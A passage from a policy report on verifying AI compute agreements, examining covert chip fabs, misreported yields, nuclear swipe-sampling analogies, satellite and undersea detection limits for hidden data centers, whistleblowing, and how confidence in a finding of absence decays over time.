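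Chinese lithography still depends partly on foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Huawei is funding Chinese lithography suppliers and pushing SMIC to use their tools. The flagship machine uses lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML. A verifier could ask Zeiss and ASML to account for every lens, but their records evidently didn't prevent these lenses from reaching China.

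### The EUV machine in Shenzhen

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had secretly built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. According to Jacobs's summary of the report, *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the team finished the machine in early 2025. It fills nearly an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not made a working chip at the time of the report. The government wants working chips by 2028, while people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

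TecnoAndroid's *In Cina arriva un'innovazione per la produzione dei chip AI* reports that former ASML engineers worked on the project, some under false names. NDTV Profit's *How The Extra Ultravoilet Lithographic Machine Became China's Project Manhattan?* reports that the project was developed entirely in secret. All three articles rely on the same Reuters investigation and its unnamed sources, so they amount to one piece of evidence. Huawei and the Chinese ministries didn't respond to requests for comment.

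If the report is right, the finished machine stayed out of the news for most of a year. The laboratory was less secret. CSIS had already written in early 2025 that Huawei was working on EUV at sites in Shenzhen and near Shanghai. It quoted Taylor Ogan, an investor based in Shenzhen, who said that thousands of people worked at the Shenzhen site and that anyone could see the new buildings on Google Earth. Outsiders knew where the work was happening but not how far it had progressed, though foreign intelligence agencies may have known more.

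The case casts more doubt on estimates of what China can do than on estimates of what it can hide. ASML's chief executive said in 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to reach this stage, when the prototype already existed or was nearly finished. Foreign specialists had similarly dismissed the method that Iraq used to enrich uranium. A verifier that rules out a secret fab because it believes the state lacks the technology could be relying on the same kind of judgment.

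The Shenzhen project is weaker evidence that a state could hide a working fab. The team had to conceal one machine that produced no chips, whereas a fab needs many machines, steady deliveries of wafers and chemicals, and outgoing shipments of chips. Several people involved also talked to reporters within a year, despite the security.

The project also shows that a manufacturer's records can list its original customers without identifying who owns its machines now. The engineers took parts from older, second-hand ASML machines and used components from Nikon and Canon machines, often bought at online auctions in China.

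By October 2026 China was openly promoting its progress in EUV. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubts that China is close to catching up with ASML. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes a light source with 15 watts of output, compared with several hundred in ASML's production machines, and judges it to be years from usable.

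### Could a whole fab stay hidden?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that "covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips" today, because a fab capable of this would be too large and complex to build unnoticed. They expect this to remain true for the next few years.

Their claim is strongest for the newest chips, which need EUV machines that only ASML sells. But an agreement that limits total FLOP also has to cover slower chips, since a state can use more of them or run them for longer. SMIC makes its 7 nm chips without EUV. A secret fab making 1,000 wafers of these chips a month would supply 10,000 H100e in under three months. To break the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, a state would need about 80 H100e running for a year, which it could make from about 22 wafers.

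Koopmanschap and Barten accept that secret fabs become more feasible as the compute threshold falls. But they argue that such a fab would still be larger and easier to find than the hidden data centers that could break the agreement at the same threshold, so the search for data centers would fail before the search for fabs.

A fab can supply many data centers, and its chips keep working after it closes. If a state ran a secret fab for two years and then dismantled it, a verifier would have to detect the fab while it was operating or find traces of its purchases afterwards.

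To find undeclared fabs, Baker proposes using satellites and other national intelligence to look for construction, checking what suppliers sell, and inspecting sites at short notice to settle suspicions. The nuclear record suggests that intelligence would matter most. Baker found four countries where the IAEA had investigated undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it was using special powers from the Security Council. The IAEA's ordinary procedures did not find the sites first in any of the four countries, though almost none of them had an Additional Protocol in force.

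### Cheating inside a declared fab

A state that already has a declared fab has little reason to build a secret one, because it could make extra chips with the same machines, staff and deliveries, and falsify its records to hide them.

Yield is the easiest number to misreport. Suppose a fab starts 20,000 wafers a month and declares a yield of 20%, which implies 864,000 H100e a year. If the true yield is 22%, the fab makes another 86,000 H100e a year. At the speed assumed earlier, those extra chips could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, which is the highest ban threshold in any of the four proposals. Ascend chips would probably take longer.

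Understating yield by two percentage points would not look suspicious, because outside estimates can differ by much more. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC's yield on AI chips had risen to about 40%, while CSIS's sources said it was still 20%. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that work but perform below specification. A cheating state could use the same ambiguity by recording slower dies as scrap and installing them in a hidden data center.

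Comparisons with other products would not be enough to verify a claimed yield for AI chips, because defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. CSIS puts SMIC's yield on Huawei's much smaller phone processors at 50% to 70%. In 2020, Nvidia's AI chips on TSMC's 7 nm process had a defect-free yield of roughly 41.5%. An inspector who knew both figures could still believe a claimed yield of either 20% or 22%.

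Resident inspectors could measure the yield themselves by testing all 8,000 dies on 100 randomly chosen finished wafers. They could then estimate a 20% yield to within about one percentage point, with 95% confidence, and would probably catch a fab that reported 20% but was really at 22%. The true margin would be wider because defects cluster and yields drift from week to week, so the inspectors would need to keep sampling. They would also have to choose the wafers before anyone at the fab sorted them, and they would need Huawei's test programs, which it would be reluctant to give to foreigners.

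Inspectors could also monitor defective dies. At 20% yield, a fab processing 20,000 wafers a month discards about 15 million dies a year. Baker proposes that inspectors and cameras observe the destruction of chips, so that a state can't claim to have destroyed chips it kept. Counting HBM as it enters the packaging plant would provide a separate check, since every hidden chip needs memory too.

A fab could also process more wafers than it reports. If a fab reported running a 20,000-wafer-a-month line at 94% of capacity but actually ran it full, the 1,200 unreported wafers a month would provide about 52,000 H100e a year. Inspectors can't treat stated capacity as a limit, because fabs can exceed it. Hua Hong reported 102.8% utilization in the second quarter of 2026. Baker suggests putting sensors on the machines or their power supply to record how much they process, and checking purchases of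 wafers and chemicals. Wasil and colleagues propose continuous monitoring of fabs, along with inspections to establish how many chips they make and of what kind.

Some false descriptions would be easy to catch. If a fab declared AI wafers as phone processors, an inspector could see the difference, because only about 80 of Huawei's AI dies fit on a wafer, compared with several hundred phone processors.

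Undeclared machines in a back room would be harder to detect from records but easier to find by inspecting the site. Inspectors could compare the building with its floor plans, search for unlisted equipment, and monitor the gates for machine parts going in and chips coming out. American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's missile factories under a 1987 treaty, but chips are much easier to smuggle out than missiles. The 192,000 good dies that a 1,000-wafer line makes in a year would weigh only about 230 kg, so inspectors at the gate would have to search small parcels.

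Toolmakers' service records could show where machines are and how heavily a fab uses them, because the tools need spare parts and regular maintenance. However, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that gaps in servicing and verification after a sale let Chinese fabs maintain restricted tools. Records can also be wrong about where a tool is. CSIS reports that two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, told American suppliers that they would use certain tools only for older chips. Those tools, along with others from a Huawei fab in Dongguan, ended up at SMIC's 7 nm site in early 2025. The move became public within months because people in the industry talked about it.

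That episode also gives China a reason to refuse inspections. According to CSIS, SMIC's use of American equipment to make 7 nm chips is illegal under American law. If SMIC opened its tool records to a verifier, it would give the verifier evidence against its suppliers. An agreement would probably have to promise that inspectors' findings would not lead to prosecutions or new sanctions, as Plan A does for smugglers.

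Even if all these checks let inspectors measure the output of a 20,000-wafer fab to within 1%, about 8,600 H100e a year would fall inside the margin of error. That amount would matter little under a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, but it would be about a hundred times what a state would need to break a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Countries that can't make AI chips

Secret chipmaking is hardly a concern in most countries. Morocco or the United Arab Emirates, for example, would have to build an advanced fab from nothing, buy nearly every machine abroad, and recruit engineers from a few companies in a few countries. A verifier could be fairly confident of noticing such an effort through the suppliers, so it could base its certificate on imports and on chips already in the country.

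Taiwan and South Korea, two of the few places that make AI chips or their memory on a large scale, rely on imported lithography machines. Their largest chipmakers sell mostly to foreign customers, and a verifier could compare those customers' records with the chipmakers' own.

China has the strongest motive to hide production, because American controls already push it to build its own supply chain and keep quiet about it. But it is also short of capacity. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the competition among many Chinese designers for the same wafers. If SMIC diverted wafers to a secret program, its paying customers would get fewer, and some might ask why. As new fabs open and the shortage eases, China could divert wafers with less risk of complaint.

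The United States would be hard to certify for a different reason. Its fabs can buy the best equipment openly, so a large order of machines would not make a Chinese verifier suspicious. Micron, one of the three main HBM makers, is American, as are many of the toolmakers whose service records the verifier would want. China would be relying on records from firms under US jurisdiction, with little to check them against except what its own inspectors saw inside the fabs.

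## Whether hidden compute leaves traces that inspectors can find

Sales records and factory inspections can show that chips are missing, but inspectors still have to find them. Nuclear inspectors can find traces at a hidden site even after the equipment is gone. They wipe surfaces with a cotton cloth and look for specks of uranium or plutonium in the dust.

### How inspectors read dust

Environmental sampling relies on the principle that every process, however tightly sealed, releases a little of its material, according to *Environmental sample analysis* by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The IAEA's *Swipe Check* says the idea came from Iraq, where inspectors could not collect ordinary samples from a bombed nuclear facility. They instead wiped the damaged equipment with cotton towels and found uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched.

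Jennifer Wagman, in *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin* (2022), describes the current procedure for collecting and analyzing swipe samples. Inspectors work in pairs and first swipe their own clothes, so that analysts can allow for dust the inspectors brought with them. One inspector then wipes surfaces with cotton cloths 10 cm square while the other handles the clean equipment. At the IAEA's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, staff relabel the samples so that analysts don't know which country they came from, and at least two laboratories examine each one.

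In bulk analysis, chemists dissolve the whole cloth and measure the average composition of the uranium and plutonium on it, which takes three to four weeks. In particle analysis, analysts use an instrument to find single uranium particles among millions of specks of dust and measure how enriched each one is. They can also learn a particle's age and the process that produced it.

The laboratories can detect less than a trillionth of a gram. A uranium oxide particle one thousandth of a millimeter across weighs about five trillionths of a gram, so they can detect a single particle. One gram of uranium oxide could form about 200 billion such particles. If cleaners removed all but one in a million, about 200,000 would remain.

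The IAEA had collected about 15,000 environmental samples from more than 450 locations in 84 countries by 2021, according to its *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear*.

### Traces in Iran and Syria

In February 2003 Iran acknowledged that a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran had made parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. It said nobody had used nuclear material there. Inspectors first visited in March, but Iran did not let them take samples until August, when they noticed "considerable modification of the premises", according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). Iran said it was turning a storage building into a laboratory. The agency warned that the changes might make its samples less accurate.

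The samples nevertheless contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that matched nothing Iran had declared. In October Iran admitted testing centrifuges at the workshop with uranium gas, according to the IAEA's November 2003 report of the same title. The tests used 1.9 kg of gas that Iran had earlier said was lost through leaking valves.

The admission did not explain the highly enriched uranium particles, since Iran said its centrifuges had never enriched beyond 1.2%. Iran said the particles came from dust on imported centrifuge parts, and the IAEA (2006) was still investigating their source in early 2006. Some traces can have innocent explanations. When inspectors found depleted uranium at another site in Tehran, the agency compared it with samples from other countries and concluded that imported containers could have carried it in.

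Syria went further than remodeling. After Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in September 2007, Syria bulldozed the remains and built over them. Inspectors arrived nearly ten months after the bombing, according to Arms Control Today. The IAEA (2008) reported that Syria gave them access to every building on the site but insisted that it had been an ordinary military installation. The IAEA (2009) told its board that the inspectors' samples contained a significant number of particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria refused to let inspectors examine the rubble, which it said it had already disposed of (IAEA 2010).

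Israel Hayom's *IAEA finds uranium at Israeli bombed site in Syria* (2025) reports that the IAEA judged in 2011 that the bombed building was "very likely" an undeclared reactor. In 2024, about 17 years after the bombing, inspectors sampled three other places that might have served the building and found many uranium particles at one of them. Arab News' *UN watchdog finds uranium traces at suspected Syrian former nuclear site* quotes an IAEA spokesman who said that some of the particles were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide.

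Particles also survived deliberate cleaning in Iran. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors found man-made uranium particles at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, three locations that Iran had never declared and had tried to "sanitize", according to the IAEA (2025). In May 2025, the agency concluded that the three locations had belonged to a secret nuclear program that ran until the early 2000s, more than fifteen years before inspectors took some of the samples. But it could not determine whether the uranium itself was still outside safeguards.

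A particle proves that material was once in a place, but not how much there was or where it went. In all these cases, inspectors also already knew which building to sample. Swipes can confirm a suspicion about a particular building, but they cannot identify which building in a country to inspect.

### What computing leaves behind

While AI chips run, they draw a lot of power, turn nearly all of it into heat, and exchange data, and their fans and transformers make noise. All of this stops when the owner switches them off. Chips do not shed any material that other electronics lack, so an empty hall that once held 10,000 of them would probably look like any other former server hall.

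The thermal signal depends entirely on whether the data center is running. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, a survey by SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, describes a drone flight over a 50-megawatt data center building whose cooling units were already on the roof. The thermal camera recorded a uniformly cold surface because the owner had not yet turned the power on.

AI inspectors would have to act faster than nuclear inspectors sometimes do. Inspectors took samples at Kalaye about five months after their first visit, and the uranium was still there. In five months, at the speed assumed earlier, a site with 10,000 H100e could do about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the level at which Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a ban. Its owner could then clear the building before inspectors got in.

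### Lasting evidence that might replace the particle

People leave uranium particles behind unintentionally and can't be sure of removing them all, and the particles point to a narrow range of activities. A few kinds of evidence about AI compute would remain after a training run, but none has all three of these qualities.

The chips are the most distinctive trace, since their serial numbers can lead back to a buyer. But unlike the dust that uranium leaves behind, this evidence is gone once the owner removes the chips. A serial number also doesn't show what the chip computed.

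Like particles, purchase records are hard for the suspected state to erase, because foreign suppliers hold copies it can't reach. But unlike a particle found at a site, a purchase record doesn't show where the goods are now, because the buyer may have resold them.

Electricity bills are another lasting record, since a utility would normally keep its bills for a customer as large as an AI data center. A site that draws 10 megawatts for a year uses about 88 million kilowatt-hours, enough for about 10²⁶ FLOP if all of it went to AI computing. Wasil and colleagues point out that economists already check China's reported growth against its electricity use. They expect energy estimates to catch only large violations, though, and a bill doesn't show whether the customer used the power for AI or for something else, such as cryptocurrency mining. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures showing that the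 United States has 137 known mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts.

Inspectors could learn far more about a training run from computer logs than from any particle. But unlike a particle, a log exists only if someone set up the machine to keep it, and the machine's owner can delete or rewrite it. Wasil and colleagues discuss chips that would automatically notify a verifier of forbidden uses. Governments would first have to agree on rules for chip design, and chips already in use might lack the feature.

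The trained model is the one thing a hidden program would be sure to keep. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, would take up about two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Inspectors could not tell from the file which building produced it, and they would have little hope of finding every copy. If a state released a model far better than its declared chips seemed able to produce, other governments would have a reason to investigate. But the state might have stolen the model or found a more efficient way to train it, and a model it never released would raise no suspicion.

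People who built or ran the site would remember it for decades and could explain what it was for, which nobody can learn from a particle alone. Unlike particles, though, witnesses can lie or be frightened into silence.

### What a verifier can detect from a distance

A data center would leave so little evidence after shutting down that the verifier needs to find it while it is running. Every method has a detection floor, a size below which it mostly fails.

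The best public test of satellite detection is a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to distinguish data centers from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every facility in the sample above 10 megawatts, the power that about 10,000 H100e need. It missed all four smaller facilities, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

A sample this small leaves a lot of room for error. If satellites could find half of all small sites, a test of four would still miss all of them about 6% of the time. How much we can infer from the perfect score at larger sites also depends on how many there were. With 30 sites, a method that misses one in ten on average would have about a 4% chance of finding them all.

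Koopmanschap and Barten give a physical reason to expect a detection floor near 10 megawatts, which makes the result more believable than four misses alone would. Satellite images reveal data centers mostly through their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100e fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only about 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so cooling towers beside such a small building are unusual. Smaller sites have more ordinary cooling equipment, which makes them harder to recognize.

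| Size of site (H100e) | Power draw | Cooling visible from outside | Satellites, if nobody is hiding the site | Satellites, if a state is hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | Large cooling plant | Work | Work in part |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for the building's size | Mostly work | Mostly fail |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those of a hospital or hotel | Mostly fail | Fail |
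| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Fail | Fail |

The last column is Koopmanschap and Barten's judgment, because Clymer's test did not include sites that a state was trying to hide. If they are right, concealment raises the detection floor about tenfold. Even the lower floor leaves room for a serious violation, since a site just under it, with 9,000 H100e, could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about 320 days.

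Inspectors who find a data center must also determine whether it is used for AI. Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. Verifiers would have to visit the undeclared ones or obtain their records to learn what they ran.

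Other instruments fill some of the gaps:

- **Infrared cameras** can show whether a site is running. Scher and Thiergart note that a data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips never stop and need constant cooling.
- **Aircraft and drones** take much sharper pictures than satellites and can view a building from the side, but the state can close its airspace.
- **Power monitoring** looks for a heavy load that barely changes between day and night. Smelters, paper mills and refrigerated warehouses have similar loads, and the method needs help from the utility.
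- **Intercepted network traffic** is less useful than it sounds, because the distinctive exchanges of a training run stay inside the building.
- **Vibration and sound sensors** could help with underground sites, but they have to be close by. Koopmanschap and Barten classify them as a way to confirm a suspicion, as swipes are.

Power records can still add to satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary may use far too much electricity.

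Public researchers miss much larger sites than Clymer's classifier did, because they have to learn that a site exists before they can study images of it. Epoch AI says it may never find some data centers because no news report, rumor or database mentions them. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of AI compute. Intelligence agencies can search more widely, but they do not publish the size of the smallest site they can detect.

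### Data centers under the sea

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines one kind of hidden site in more detail. Companies have put servers in sealed steel capsules on the seabed, where cold water replaces most of the cooling equipment that analysts look for in satellite images of sites on land. Microsoft ran 864 servers off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial capsules off Hainan.

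The study, published in September 2026, examines whether other governments could detect a cluster of 100,000 H100e at a depth of about 35 meters. The cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, at least 600 times as much as Microsoft's capsule. This estimate is higher than the one in the table above because it includes more networking equipment and allows for newer chips. The study assumes 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Its results are rough calculations, since nobody has built anything like this or tried to find it.

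Heat is the most obvious signal, because the sea has to absorb all of it. The estimated warming is the heat released each second divided by the energy needed to warm the water flowing past in that second by one degree. In a calm lake, 150 megawatts spread across a cluster 300 meters wide would warm the water by about 0.7°C, or about 2.4°C in summer, when only the top 10 meters mix. A satellite might detect either change. On most open coasts, currents would dilute the heat until the change was smaller than the sea's natural variation of 0.3°C to 0.5°C.

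Satellites are also badly suited to the job. Those that measure sea temperature well have coarse resolution, and a newer commercial satellite with 3.5-meter resolution uses a different infrared band. Korean researchers tracked warm water from a nuclear plant for 100 km, but the plant had a capacity of about 5,900 megawatts and released its water at the surface.

Sound travels better. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply, and the study estimates the whole cluster's noise at 127 to 147 decibels, give or take 15. A microphone could pick out the hum at about 75 decibels, so it would still be detectable after losing 52 to 72 decibels. In a simple formula for shallow water, the loss is 15 times the logarithm of the distance in meters, which gives a detection range of 3 to 60 km. The study narrows this to 5 to 20 km because the seabed absorbs sound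 over longer distances.

A state's territorial waters extend about 22 km from its coast, so the microphones would usually have to be inside those waters. Ships, wind farms and offshore platforms hum at the same frequencies as a cluster. To identify a cluster, the verifier would probably have to send a small underwater vehicle to map the seabed with sonar, and the researchers say an agreement would have to allow this explicitly.

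A verifier would have its best chance of finding the cluster while the state was building it. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay power cables of the necessary size. Most carry transponders that report their positions, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has switched its transponder off. The steel capsules would come from a small number of shipyards, which satellites can also watch. Such surveillance would not help if the state had laid the cables before the agreement began, or if the work looked like an ordinary commercial project.

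Repairs might also reveal the site. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. A cluster six times as large might stop every half hour if faults rose in proportion to size. Technicians on land can reseat a cable or clean a connector, but underwater the state would need either frequent visits by ship or a large stock of spare equipment installed in advance.

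Teague and colleagues conclude that an offshore cluster might escape detection, but that other governments would more likely notice its construction or maintenance. They consider underground sites and data centers disguised as ordinary industrial buildings easier options for a state that wants to cheat. The study is therefore much less reassuring about land, where deliveries and repairs attract little attention. They expect land sites to be easier to detect once built, but do not calculate the chances of detection.

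### What people can add

The number of people who know about a site depends on more than its power draw. Wasil and colleagues include contractors and local residents among possible whistleblowers, along with employees. If each person who knows about a hidden site independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is about 87% with 200 such people and about 18% with 20.

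Splitting a program among many small sites protects it less against reports from staff than against satellites. Twenty sites of 5,000 H100e could each be too small for satellites to detect. But if each site needed 20 people, 400 would know about part of the program, and by the same arithmetic the chance of a report within a year would be about 98%. The true figure could be much lower, because the state would choose its staff and intimidate them.

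Wasil and colleagues propose offering whistleblowers rewards, legal protection and secure ways to report. Their precedent is the American securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. Three people shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch, which agreed in 2016 to pay $415 million to settle. But they were reporting a company to their own government, whereas an engineer at a secret government site would be reporting that government to foreigners and would need protection for relatives at home or a way for the whole family to leave.

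A government could also stop its staff from contacting the verifier. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face interviews, so that employees can talk without having to seek anyone out. But interviewers can only meet people they know about, and the staff of a hidden site would not be on any list. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would track where AI researchers work. If several specialists left their declared jobs and nobody could say where they had gone, the verifier would know whom to ask about.

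Interviews are most useful when the interviewer has something to check the answers against. In 2003 the IAEA met the man who had run Iran's centrifuge research from 1992 to 2001, but only after its swipe samples had contradicted Iran's official account. An AI inspector would need other evidence, such as the serial numbers of missing chips or an unexplained power bill. A tip from a witness could also make sound sensors and drones useful, because they can check a single address but could never search a whole country.

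## How quickly a finding of absence goes out of date

A finding of absence describes a country as it was when inspectors searched it. The state can start a secret program the next day. Even if the state does nothing, the finding can go out of date because developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less compute. A hidden stock of 5,000 chips that was too small to matter when the verifier signed the certificate may matter three years later.

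### Why there is less and less to find

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites estimates that, as training methods improve, the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 H100e today, a similar model would need about 33,000 a year from now at the slow end and fewer than 1,700 at the fast end.

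Part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure. A measure that covers only a model's main training run leaves out other ways to make it more capable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes three:

- fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training
- distillation, or training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one
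- letting a model work longer on each question, which takes no extra training at all

A secret program benefits from better methods only if its staff know them. They could learn the methods from published papers, steal them or work them out themselves.

Chips are also improving. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. In the leading systems, performance per chip rose 1.6-fold a year, but performance per watt rose only 1.34-fold because newer chips draw more power. Performance per chip rose more slowly for AI chips in general, by about 1.38-fold a year in 16-bit arithmetic.

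As chips become more energy-efficient, each H100e needs less electricity and cooling, which makes a hidden site harder to spot. The number of H100e a cheat needs doesn't fall, because the unit already accounts for faster chips. A 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100e with one generation of chips could hold about 18,000 two years later. The state would have to obtain the newer chips secretly, though, so if verifiers track new chips successfully, a hidden site is limited to old ones.

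Developers are also learning to spread one training run over many sites. The chips in a run normally exchange results constantly, so companies keep them close together. With low-bandwidth methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and then the sites combine their copies. Sending a full copy of a two-terabyte model every ten seconds would need a connection of 1.6 terabits per second, but sending one every hour would need only about 4.4 gigabits per second, which a commercial fiber line can carry.

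Barnett notes that both frontier companies and smaller groups have continued to publish research in 2026 on splitting training among several locations. Companies have legitimate reasons to want these methods. If past growth continued, the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, more than any existing industrial site, and Pilz and colleagues expect that companies may spread training across several sites instead. A state planning to cheat could then use methods that companies had developed for legitimate use.

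Memory still limits this. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 16 of them have about 1.3 terabytes, which is too little to hold the two-terabyte model, let alone the working data that training needs. Barnett therefore suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. If that failed, governments could lower the cluster size at which monitoring begins, which would be more intrusive, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, which a competent adversary might disguise. According to Astral Codex Ten, delays and memory shortages also make hundreds of small, ordinary chips a poor substitute for one H100.

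### When the need falls below the detection floor

Satellites have a detection floor of about 10,000 H100e. If a forbidden capability needs 100,000 H100e today and that requirement falls 3-fold a year, it will reach the floor in about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3). If it falls 6-fold a year, it will get there in about 1.3 years.

| Need falls each year by a factor of | Time to reach 10,000 H100e | Time to reach 1,000 H100e | Time to reach 16 H100e |
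|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.0 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 60 | 7 months | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |

The last column uses the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

These times assume that the floor stays at 10,000 H100e. If the state can also get new chips, the floor rises as performance per watt improves, and the 2.1 years shrink to about 1.7. Concealment matters more, because Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a concealed site of even 100,000 H100e. A verifier that relied on satellites would therefore have no time in this example.

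Even if verifiers track every new chip and so need to search for hidden ones only once, that search would have to find sites as small as those that will matter when the agreement ends. If the compute needed starts at 100,000 H100e and falls to a third each year, it would be about 410 H100e at the end of a five-year agreement. If it falls to a sixth each year, it would be about 13. Inspectors who ruled out only sites above 10,000 H100e on the first day could have missed a store of 5,000, which would become sufficient after about two years and nine months at the slower rate.

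### A fixed danger and a moving frontier

How fast a finding of absence goes out of date depends on what governments fear. Some worry about a particular capability, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. That capability stays just as dangerous while the compute needed to reach it falls. If the requirement falls 3-fold a year, 10,000 hidden H100e could do two years from now what takes 90,000 today.

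Other governments worry mainly about falling behind, so they care about the size of the secret program relative to the open ones. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year in Pilz and colleagues' data. If the largest open site had 1 million H100e today and kept growing at that pace, it would have about 6.3 million after two years. A hidden stock that stayed at 10,000 H100e would shrink from 1% of the largest site to 0.16%. Better algorithms would help both programs, so they wouldn't close the gap. These governments could find an old certificate more reassuring as time passed.

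The longer a pause in open AI programs lasts, the less time a secret program may need to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. If only the leader stopped, the rival would need 12 months to catch up, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. In a mutual pause, the gap stays the same, but both countries keep installing chips and their compute doubles every six months. If the rival starts a secret program one year into the pause, it catches up in 8.6 months. If it starts after two years, it needs only 5.7 months.

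Inspectors who need ten months to detect a secret program would be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year later. Gan's model treats monitoring as a constant monthly chance of detection. Monitoring just strong enough to deter cheating at the start would give inspectors a 32% chance of detecting a secret program before it catches up. With the same monitoring, that chance would fall to about 24% after a year and 17% after two.

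Gan's inputs are illustrative, and the model assumes the rival secretly runs its whole national program. A program limited to a small share of the country's chips would be slower. The window shrinks because compute keeps growing, so it would not shrink in this way if the agreement also froze chip production.

A certificate could also lose most of its value suddenly. Barnett estimates that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a single cluster of a few chips. If a state trained a dangerous model before the agreement began, ruling out large hidden sites would not show that nobody was using it. The state also could not prove that it had deleted every copy.

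### How doubt returns after a clean search

Even if the amount of compute that mattered never changed, a government should become less confident in a finding of absence each year because the inspected state could start a new program. Suppose a search with a detection probability, d, of 90% found nothing and lowered the probability of an undeclared program from 20% to 2.4%. If there is a 5% chance each year that a program starts, the probability a year later is 2.4% plus 5% of the remaining 97.6%, or about 7.3%. The 5% is invented, and the true rate might rise if the agreement became more burdensome to obey or cheating became easier.

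Without another search, the probability would pass 10%, the limit for restraint in the earlier example, after about 19 months and reach about 25% after five years.

A new search after one year would restore much of the lost confidence if its detection probability, d, were high enough. If d were still 90% and inspectors again found nothing, the probability that undeclared compute exists would fall from 7.3% to about 0.8%. If d had dropped to 50%, that probability would fall only to about 3.8%, which is higher than it was a year earlier.

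If inspectors repeated the search every year, the probability that undeclared compute exists would settle into a cycle, rising by up to five percentage points between searches and falling after each clean result.

| Detection probability of each yearly search | Settles just after a clean search at | Rises before the next search to |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 30% | 12% | 17% |
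| 10% | 47% | 50% |

With d at 10%, a government would eventually think cheating about as likely as not, even if every inspection had been clean. With d at 50%, its estimate of the chance of cheating would reach the 10% limit just before each new search. A program needing 100,000 H100e might start in the top row of the table and move down within a few years as the compute it needed shrank, even if inspectors worked as hard as ever.

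The table also assumes that each search has the same chance of finding a program, even if earlier searches missed it. If a state has chosen a site that the method can't detect, repeating the method won't help. Suppose half of new programs would be found at the next yearly search and the other half never would. The average d for a new program would be 50%, but after ten years of clean searches the probability of a hidden program would be about 25%, even if the government had been certain at the start that there was none. Inspectors would do better to change methods from year to year than to repeat the one that worked best in the first year.

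The IAEA renews its broader conclusion every year for the same reason, but the amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't fall threefold a year.

### What could slow the decay

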